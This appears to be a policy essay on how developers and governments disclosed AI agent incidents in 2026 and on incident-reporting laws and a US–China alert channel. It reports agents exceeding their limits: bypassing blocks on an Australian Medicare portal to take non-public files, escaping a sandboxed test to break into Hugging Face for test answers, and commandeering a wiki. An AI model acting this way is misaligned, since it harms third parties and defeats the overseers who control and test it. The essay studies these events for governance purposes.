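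The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied governments that want to share sensitive information but fear exposing intelligence sources or commercial secrets. They argue that these governments will share more with an international body that can keep the information confidential. The CIA's reports on Kyshtym are this kind of information. The argument applies less well to a government's own accidents, because the government may fear the recipient more than a leak. Confidentiality protects a secret from third parties, but it does not change *R* if the recipient is the rival.

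*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) warns that careless sharing of findings about dangerous capabilities could speed up the AI race, and recommends sharing them with government AI safety institutes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) proposes that the two institutes withhold the most sensitive information from the network by default, and perhaps share it with trusted allies. The states most likely to need the information could then be warned last about an incident in a rival's laboratory.

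No published model seems to cover a government deciding whether to report an AI incident. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) found only forensic, institutional and policy analyses of the Hugging Face incident, apart from one informal game-theoretic reading. The nearest work on disclosure deals with software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI makes searching for flaws almost effortless, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them. If so, a government has less reason to keep an incident secret for fear of revealing a weakness to attackers.

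### Whether the state is one actor

Most of these models give the whole state one set of interests and one decision:

| Model | Who decides | How it treats the state |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling, Dye and Verrecchia | A seller or manager | States do not appear, so applying the result to one treats it as a single person |
| Malani and Laxminarayan | "The country" | The same actor pays for tests, sees the results and reports; the 2006 draft adds a government that may undervalue its people |
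| Ge | A national leader | The leader sees at once how severe the outbreak is |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Each state chooses one level of safety |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Two countries | Each country restrains itself or advances as a unit |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Governments play no part |

Saak and Hennessy model local health agencies that ask a state or federal agency for help with a suspected outbreak (*A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*). The higher agency cannot grant every request, so local agencies have a reason to be strategic about when they ask. National leaders may therefore get a distorted account even when nobody fears punishment.

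Fear of punishment widens the gap. Suppose a country has no race to lose and would gain 1 by reporting an accident, because it would receive foreign aid worth 3 and lose 2 to sanctions. The plant director gets none of that aid, so more of it would not change his choice. He would lose a job worth 5 to him by reporting, while silence carries a 50% chance of a punishment worth 8, an average loss of 4, so he stays silent. He would report if his chance of being caught rose above 62.5%, or if he would lose less than 4 by reporting honestly.

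## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026, and when

In the AI incidents of 2026, the first decision about disclosure usually fell to a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems, and not to a government as in the models of disclosure. In some cases nobody outside the company knew what its AI agents had done.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government heard | When the public heard | Who found it |
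|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents and a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Some weeks before 4 September | By 7 September | 4 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents and US government sites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September | Unclear |
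| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent and the New South Wales government | About the start of October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | OpenAI |

The column for governments has the fewest firm dates, and the only exact one is for the Medicare case. Australia's parliament has since published the officials' emails about that case, so it is unusually clear how the news got from the company to the prime minister.

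### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Medicare portal gives researchers aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs it on an old system. On the morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got around blocks on the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

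Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI began searching the records of its past tests for similar behaviour, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled on 23 November at a senator's request.

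OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September that its own agent had broken in. It emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws, which would suit an outside researcher better than a company reporting a break-in by its own agent. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts".

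The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI recorded the breach after about 54 days and told the agency 29 days later. The government told the public 14 days after that. OpenAI may have known somewhat earlier than 12 August, which would shorten the first period and lengthen the second.

The 29 days carried the most risk, because the weakness that had let the agent in was still there and Services Australia did not know it had anything to fix. An intruder with worse intentions could have used the same weakness until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach. The harm appears to have been slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

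### Two weeks inside the Australian government

The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and Services Australia's security staff saw it on Friday afternoon, during a daily review of the inbox. They began checking the claim on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real, rated the incident's impact as low, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and shut the portal.

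Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, heard about the incident on 17 September, in what the agency had planned as a regular catch-up. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. One of Gallagher's staff had suggested bringing in the institute early the following week because "we will get asked when they were advised".

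By then officials were worried that OpenAI would publish first. The company had just disclosed six other incidents, and said it would publish further ones within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the security chief at Services Australia, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". A briefing for the minister the same day noted media interest in such incidents.

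Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on 24 September, the same day he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He was there for the United Nations General Assembly, where he had called for international limits on AI. A journalist asked whether he had waited to speak to Altman, or because the news would help his argument. Albanese replied, "This was about ascertaining the facts", according to the transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026).

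The dates largely support him. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports Gallagher as saying that officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese spoke two days later. McDonald's message shows that the agency wanted to control when the public heard, but nothing in the documents suggests that anyone planned to keep the breach secret for good. The opposition's deputy leader, Jane Hume, also declined to accuse Albanese of staging the announcement. She told a radio station that she would always choose "cock-up" over conspiracy. In AAP's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026), she complained that the government had detected the breach only because OpenAI reported it.

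Still, the government had known of a confirmed breach for nine days and said nothing. It explained that it wanted the facts first, which was also OpenAI's reason for the delay that Albanese called "way too long". The government's delay was shorter, and the portal was offline for most of it, so its silence did not leave the same weakness open to other intruders. But the operators of other government websites got no public warning that agents might be getting into their systems too.

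The first public account was also incomplete, despite the delay. On 24 September Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared to have been "entirely normal". According to the tabled documents, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of the three, which belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites.

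### The Sydney hearing

OpenAI apologised to Australians in a blog post in late September and promised to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee on AI (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). Sam Altman declined to appear. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, his presence would have drawn more coverage and helped the company win over the public.

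At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon opened with another apology and gave two explanations for the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone affected, but had now learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had contacted ministers, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

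The second explanation fits the choice of mailbox. It also resembles what happened next in Canberra, where security staff also treated the breach as a technical problem and told the AI Safety Institute late. The first explanation explains less, because OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the portal's weakness in August even if investigators needed weeks to reconstruct what the agent did.

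Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. The Medicare case may therefore be unusual mainly because a government published its own account.

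Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, another American developer, also gave evidence. He said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case of its models getting into Australian government systems without permission. If it did find one, he said, it would tell the authorities within days. Only Anthropic has the transcripts, so the committee could not check the result itself. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

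### Late discovery and late disclosure

OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it disclosed this quickly. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out, but did not say whose agent it was. According to the incident report OpenAI published in August, it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

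OpenAI deserves some credit for that speed, though staying silent would have been risky once Hugging Face had evidence and was looking for the culprit. The more important delay was the week when the company running the test did not know what its agents had done, so a duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have changed almost nothing.

The Medicare breach involved both kinds of delay, and OpenAI has since tried to reduce each. It is searching its tests back to November 2025 for old incidents. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. A smaller company might be unable to afford this, or might prefer not to learn what it would find. To catch new incidents, OpenAI monitors training runs as they happen, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South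 Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. If so, the company's own practices caused much of the delay in the Medicare case, rather than technical difficulty.

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and that the company had disclosed this on 30 July. Up to four months passed between the first breach and the disclosure, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the breaches.

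OpenAI appears to have been late in disclosing the German wiki incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a communally edited website and used it as a message board. The company acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after the news agency Reuters revealed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

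OpenAI argued that the two incidents were different in kind. It said it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident because it affected another company, whereas the wiki had looked like a research finding about how agents behave. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted this distinction. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its operators had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

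OpenAI added that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define one. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines. A company unsure whether an event counts as reportable can also ask the regulator, which takes less time than writing a new framework.

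### What developers kept from governments

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. After the wiki story broke, Ryan said the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if it refused after that date, it withheld a relevant case. If it refused earlier, it may have had little to tell, though it could have disclosed the breach later. Two members writing on their own cannot compel an answer, so OpenAI faced no penalty for refusing.

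European officials may have known more. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the press coverage, the Commission also knew and said nothing in public. If it arrived afterwards, OpenAI told the regulator only under pressure from the press. Publishing the date would have shown which was true without revealing anything sensitive about the incident.

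Governments also did not know about each other's cases. When Albanese spoke on 24 September, he was unaware of any besides Australia's. Within two days he was responding to news that agents had got into the sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he spoke of dozens of cases. Only OpenAI could see that these were parts of one problem, and it notified the affected organisations one at a time.

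OpenAI had made a similar choice three years earlier. After an intruder breached the company's security, its executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but reportedly did not tell the FBI, other law enforcement agencies or the public. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that they did not go public because the attacker had taken no information about customers or partners. That is a reasonable test for deciding which customers to warn, but a government might also want to know who had got into a leading AI company and what else they were after.

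### Whether candour paid

After Albanese's announcement, the government set up a taskforce, referred the breach to the parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", although Marles said officials were still working out whether OpenAI had broken any law. The case strengthened the government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

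In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, although critics might see it as a penalty for disclosure. The investigation also covered the whole industry, so a company could not have avoided it by staying silent.

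OpenAI lost time against its competitors by pausing training. In August it announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models after disclosing that agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI chose to pause, and it would have had reason to stop and fix its controls even if it had told nobody. But a developer can carry on training if it keeps an incident secret, and will find continuing harder to defend once it has announced the incident.

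The Medicare email looks like a mistake if judged only by the company's self-interest. The breach would probably have stayed secret without it, and reporting it led to a diplomatic complaint, a possible police referral and a public apology. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. An executive at a rival company who watched the Sydney hearing could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion.

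But much of the criticism was about how OpenAI reported the breach. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long and had written to a public mailbox, and Kwon conceded both points. OpenAI might have fared better if it had telephoned the government in August. At the hearing Kwon could cite the New South Wales case, which the company had reported within 48 hours, as evidence that it had improved. OpenAI also had reason to report even if it got no credit for doing so, because its engineers, the affected organisations or reporters could each have revealed the breach later, and Albanese would then have announced a cover-up.

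## Reporting laws, unclear causes and the advantage of not knowing

At the Sydney hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents. The European Union, California and China already have such duties, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. But most apply only after serious harm, and a company that has not looked for incidents usually has nothing to report.

### What the laws require

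California's SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
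- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident the same way.

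Under the EU's AI Act, according to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models and requires developers to report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more precise deadlines for Article 55, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

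| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty for failing to report on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | The company becomes aware of the incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | National authorities | Set by member states |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
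| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

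*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's shorter reporting deadline a "marked departure" from California's. Under New York's law, every frontier developer must report, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million.

China's rules set shorter deadlines, though they were not written for AI. Under measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. The lowest reportable grade includes leaks of more than a million people's data and direct losses above 5 million yuan. Operators face heavier punishment if a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm. The organisation whose network suffers the incident is mainly responsible for reporting it, so a Chinese developer whose agent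 broke into a foreign company might not have to report it. A 2023 regulation covers providers of generative AI, but it mainly concerns unlawful content and misuse by users.

None of these duties requires anyone to warn another country. California's officials may pass reports to the federal government, and New York's may pass them to other government bodies, but neither has to. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's act lets European authorities share reports with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

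### Why the duties begin after harm

Gomez and colleagues found that both the EU act and SB 53 mostly require confirmed harm, even for dangers that are best stopped before anyone is hurt. Under California's first category, for example, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only when someone is injured. The developer may notice the theft the same day, but any injury would happen somewhere else, perhaps months later, and the developer might never connect it with the stolen model.

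Gomez and colleagues attribute this partly to missing definitions. Without an agreed way to describe a dangerous capability or a near miss, legislators fall back on deaths and damage, which already have legal definitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found a similar pattern outside the United States and China. The prohibitions it examined restricted what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do.

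According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Among other changes, they limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

There are reasonable arguments for waiting for harm before requiring a report. Harm is easier to verify than danger, and a law that made every alarming test result reportable could penalise the companies that test most. But the California thresholds leave a large gap. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people but falls below both 50 casualties and $1 billion. EU rules for banks and other financial firms use lower thresholds on several measures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000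 in losses.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty under the state laws to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require far more harm than the attack caused. The fourth, deception by the model, applies only if every part of its definition is met.

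It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. That could count as deception, but they may have used every available means to complete the task without hiding anything. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

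The hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody and cost relatively little, far less than 50 casualties or $1 billion. One could argue that agents able to break out of a test and into another company are exactly what the legislators feared, but this reading could make nearly every advance meet the requirement, because almost any model can do more damage as it becomes more capable.

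Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI published its incident report, and later evidence could change their answer. Their main criticism, which does not depend on that answer, is that a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has risen before it knows whether to report, although officials need the report to judge those questions themselves. Even a compulsory report could be short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally.

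European law may have applied more broadly. The code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did too little harm to count as a serious incident, or that the rules did not cover the unreleased model involved.

### How not knowing becomes an advantage

Strategic ignorance works because a duty to report usually depends on what a company knows, which it learns through testing and investigation. A company can therefore make a report less likely without lying. It can test less, investigate slowly, or discuss a worrying result without writing it down.

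Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its old logs contain a reportable incident, and that nobody else could find it. Finding the incident would let the company fix a flaw, for a gain of 3, but would also oblige it to report, for a loss of 5. Searching the logs would leave the company worse off by an average of 0.2 × (5 − 3), or 0.4, even if the search itself were free.

The American state laws leave some room for developers to benefit from not knowing about risks. Large developers must regularly send officials a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, so those that do few assessments have little to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty rewards developers for skipping assessments unless the law sets a minimum standard. Both states also require large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks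 and to follow it, but each developer writes its own framework and can make it undemanding.

The best-known experiment on avoiding knowledge involved much smaller stakes. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Fourteen of 19 (74%) chose the equal split.

In another version, choosers knew that they would receive $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would receive. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case the $6 option was better for the stranger too. Choosers could find out at no cost by clicking a button, but 14 of 32, or 44%, did not. Among the 16 choosers for whom the payments were the same as in the first version, only six, or 38%, chose the equal split.

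Many people who act fairly when they know the consequences will therefore avoid finding out and take the extra dollar. Nobody would have punished them for knowing, so a legal duty to report would add to the temptation not to find out. But the sample was small, and the experiment does not show how often a company would refuse to investigate. Companies also have good reasons to investigate, because an undetected flaw can ruin a product, and engineers often want to know why something failed.

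Avoiding knowledge may nevertheless be easier for an organisation than for an individual. The manager who declines to pay for a search may not be the person who would have to sign the report, and neither has to feel that they hid anything. Whoever orders the search may be blamed for what it finds. A company can still choose to look, as OpenAI did with its expensive search of its old tests. It began that search after Hugging Face had exposed one attack, when outsiders had become more likely to find others.

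### When the same log has several explanations

Suppose a developer's logs show that one of its agents entered a hospital's server at night with a genuine password and copied some files. The entry could have at least four explanations, and each gives the developer an argument for waiting:

| Possible explanation | Argument for not reporting yet |
|---|---|
| The model went beyond its task | It may not have deceived anyone, as California's fourth category requires |
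| A customer told it to steal the files | The company can close the account and treat the case as a breach of its terms |
| Staff set up the test badly and gave it the password | The agent only used the access it had |
| A human intruder took over the agent's account | It looks like an ordinary cybercrime, which the hospital can report |

The European deadlines limit this kind of delay but do not rule it out. Under Article 73, a company must report immediately once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. The 15-day limit starts when the company learns of the incident, so it cannot wait indefinitely for proof of the cause. But an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, so a company that is unsure about this can argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident.

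New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. This is a fair defence in court, and it does not extend the 72-hour reporting deadline. But lawyers preparing it may advise against an early report that names the model as the cause.

An unclear cause also gives governments plausible deniability. The Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak lasted because animals nearby had died of the disease. A government whose experimental AI agent damaged a foreign network could likewise blame criminals, and the logs that would disprove that claim might be on its own servers.

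For the first few days, honest uncertainty can look the same as uncertainty used as an excuse. Investigators who want an answer preserve the logs, try to reproduce the behaviour and ask the affected organisation what it saw. They also tell that organisation what it needs to know to protect itself, because the protective steps rarely depend on the cause. The hospital should change its password whichever explanation is right, just as Services Australia needed to fix its portal. An organisation's claim to be unsure is also less believable when its actions contradict it, as when Chinese health officials prepared the provinces for an epidemic while telling the public that the risk was low.

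### Making doubt and ignorance less useful

A "should have known" standard treats a company as knowing what a careful company would have found. In the example of the old logs, suppose outsiders now have a 50% chance of exposing any incident, and the company would then pay a fine of 6 for failing to look. Leaving the logs alone costs it 0.2 × 0.5 × 6, or 0.6, on average, so searching becomes cheaper. If the chance of exposure is only 30%, the expected fine falls to 0.36 and the company again does better not to look. Leniency for companies that report their own incidents would instead lower the expected cost of searching, by making a report less costly.

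New York has adopted part of this standard. Its reporting clock starts when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by postponing a formal decision. But the clock does not start if the company never learned those facts because it never opened its logs. A stronger rule would have to define how carefully developers must search their records, which is difficult because the records are enormous and an incident that looks obvious in hindsight may have been a single line among billions.

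A duty to monitor avoids some of this difficulty, because a regulator can penalise a company for failing to look for incidents without having to prove what it would have found. Article 55 requires developers to track serious incidents as well as report them. Under the code of practice, they must follow news reports, research and incident databases, give outsiders a way to report problems, and keep the records for at least five years. Monitoring has drawbacks, including less privacy for users whose conversations are logged, and a company can still do it badly.

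Reporting rules that apply before harm occurs would remove the longest delay. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of whatever would most change officials' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Such a rule would easily cover the Hugging Face breach.

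A company can file a provisional report before it knows the cause of an incident. It states what it knows by the deadline, marks what it does not know and corrects the report later. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and China's rules let operators send the basic facts first and add the cause once they have established it. The code of practice requires an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

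California and New York allow amended reports but do not require them, so a mistaken first account can go uncorrected. Their reporting forms must also include why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a company still unsure of the cause may be unable to explain. A box for "suspected, cause unknown" and a rule that a first report is not an admission of fault would both help.

The main objection to broad triggers is that officials would receive too many reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the volume of automated alerts already burdens the people who check them, and reports to a government could do the same. According to the study of twenty jurisdictions, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. If every such case went to an emergency office within 72 hours, its staff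 might miss a dangerous one.

Much of this burden depends on how the law sorts reports. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring urgent notices only for a small number of severe incidents and letting companies report the rest periodically, in some cases as anonymous totals. EU financial rules require firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. Applied to AI, that rule would turn 19 similar escapes into one report. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents they sorted to cover serious risks, so that sample cannot show how many reports a year of ordinary testing would produce.

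A government that has assigned nobody to read incident reports could struggle to handle even a small number of them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

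## The US–China incident channel and the motives to stay silent

When a company promptly reports a dangerous AI incident to its government, the government still has to decide whether to tell a rival country. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about such incidents, but by early December they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

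### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The idea dated from 2023, when American and Chinese leaders discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, and Xi Jinping seemed to favour an emergency line. Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

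On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met a Chinese team under Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI and as part of their trade consultations.

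Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and another exchange of views by November. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI" but said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

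On 10 November, Bessent said either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. His description of the channel differed slightly from the one he gave in September. A criminal group using a foreign model to attack a power grid would threaten national security, but it is less clear whether the country where the model was built would have to report the attack as an incident involving "its" model.

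The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" without explaining them. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

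It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In September, the Korea Times expected it to coincide with the Shenzhen summit. But five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, so the leaders' conversation apparently didn't count as the exchange. A single report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Neither government appears to have said by 3 December whether that meeting happened or what it decided. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

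The public statements do not specify what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and what happens to a side that fails to report.

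### What a warning could give away

A useful warning can be very short. The country under attack needs to know which networks an agent has entered, when, and how to shut it out, but not how the model scored on tests. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggests that cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported. But a rival can learn from even a bare alert that some company has an agent capable of getting into the network, perhaps months before the company planned to show anyone. The alert reveals more about the agent's abilities if the network is well defended, so governments may be most reluctant to report incidents involving the most capable agents.

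Admitting that a model's weights were stolen carries a different risk, because the government may not know who took them. If the thieves work for the rival, a warning reveals that investigators have noticed the theft and gives the rival time to hide its copy. If they are criminals, the rival learns that a copy exists and may try to buy it. But criminals with a powerful hacking model threaten both countries. Bessent wants agreed procedures for non-state actors as well as runaway agents, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. A government could tell its rival what the stolen model can do without saying how the thieves got it.

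Some reports would also spread a dangerous method. If an AI agent has found an unknown flaw in widely used software, anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it until the maker fixes it. The reporting government cannot withhold the details for long, because the victim needs them to close the flaw. A government can more easily warn about a biological weapon without passing on the method. For example, it could name the suspect and say that a model has helped them work towards a pathogen.

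### Log4j and who hears first

Since September 2021, China's rules have required companies to report software flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

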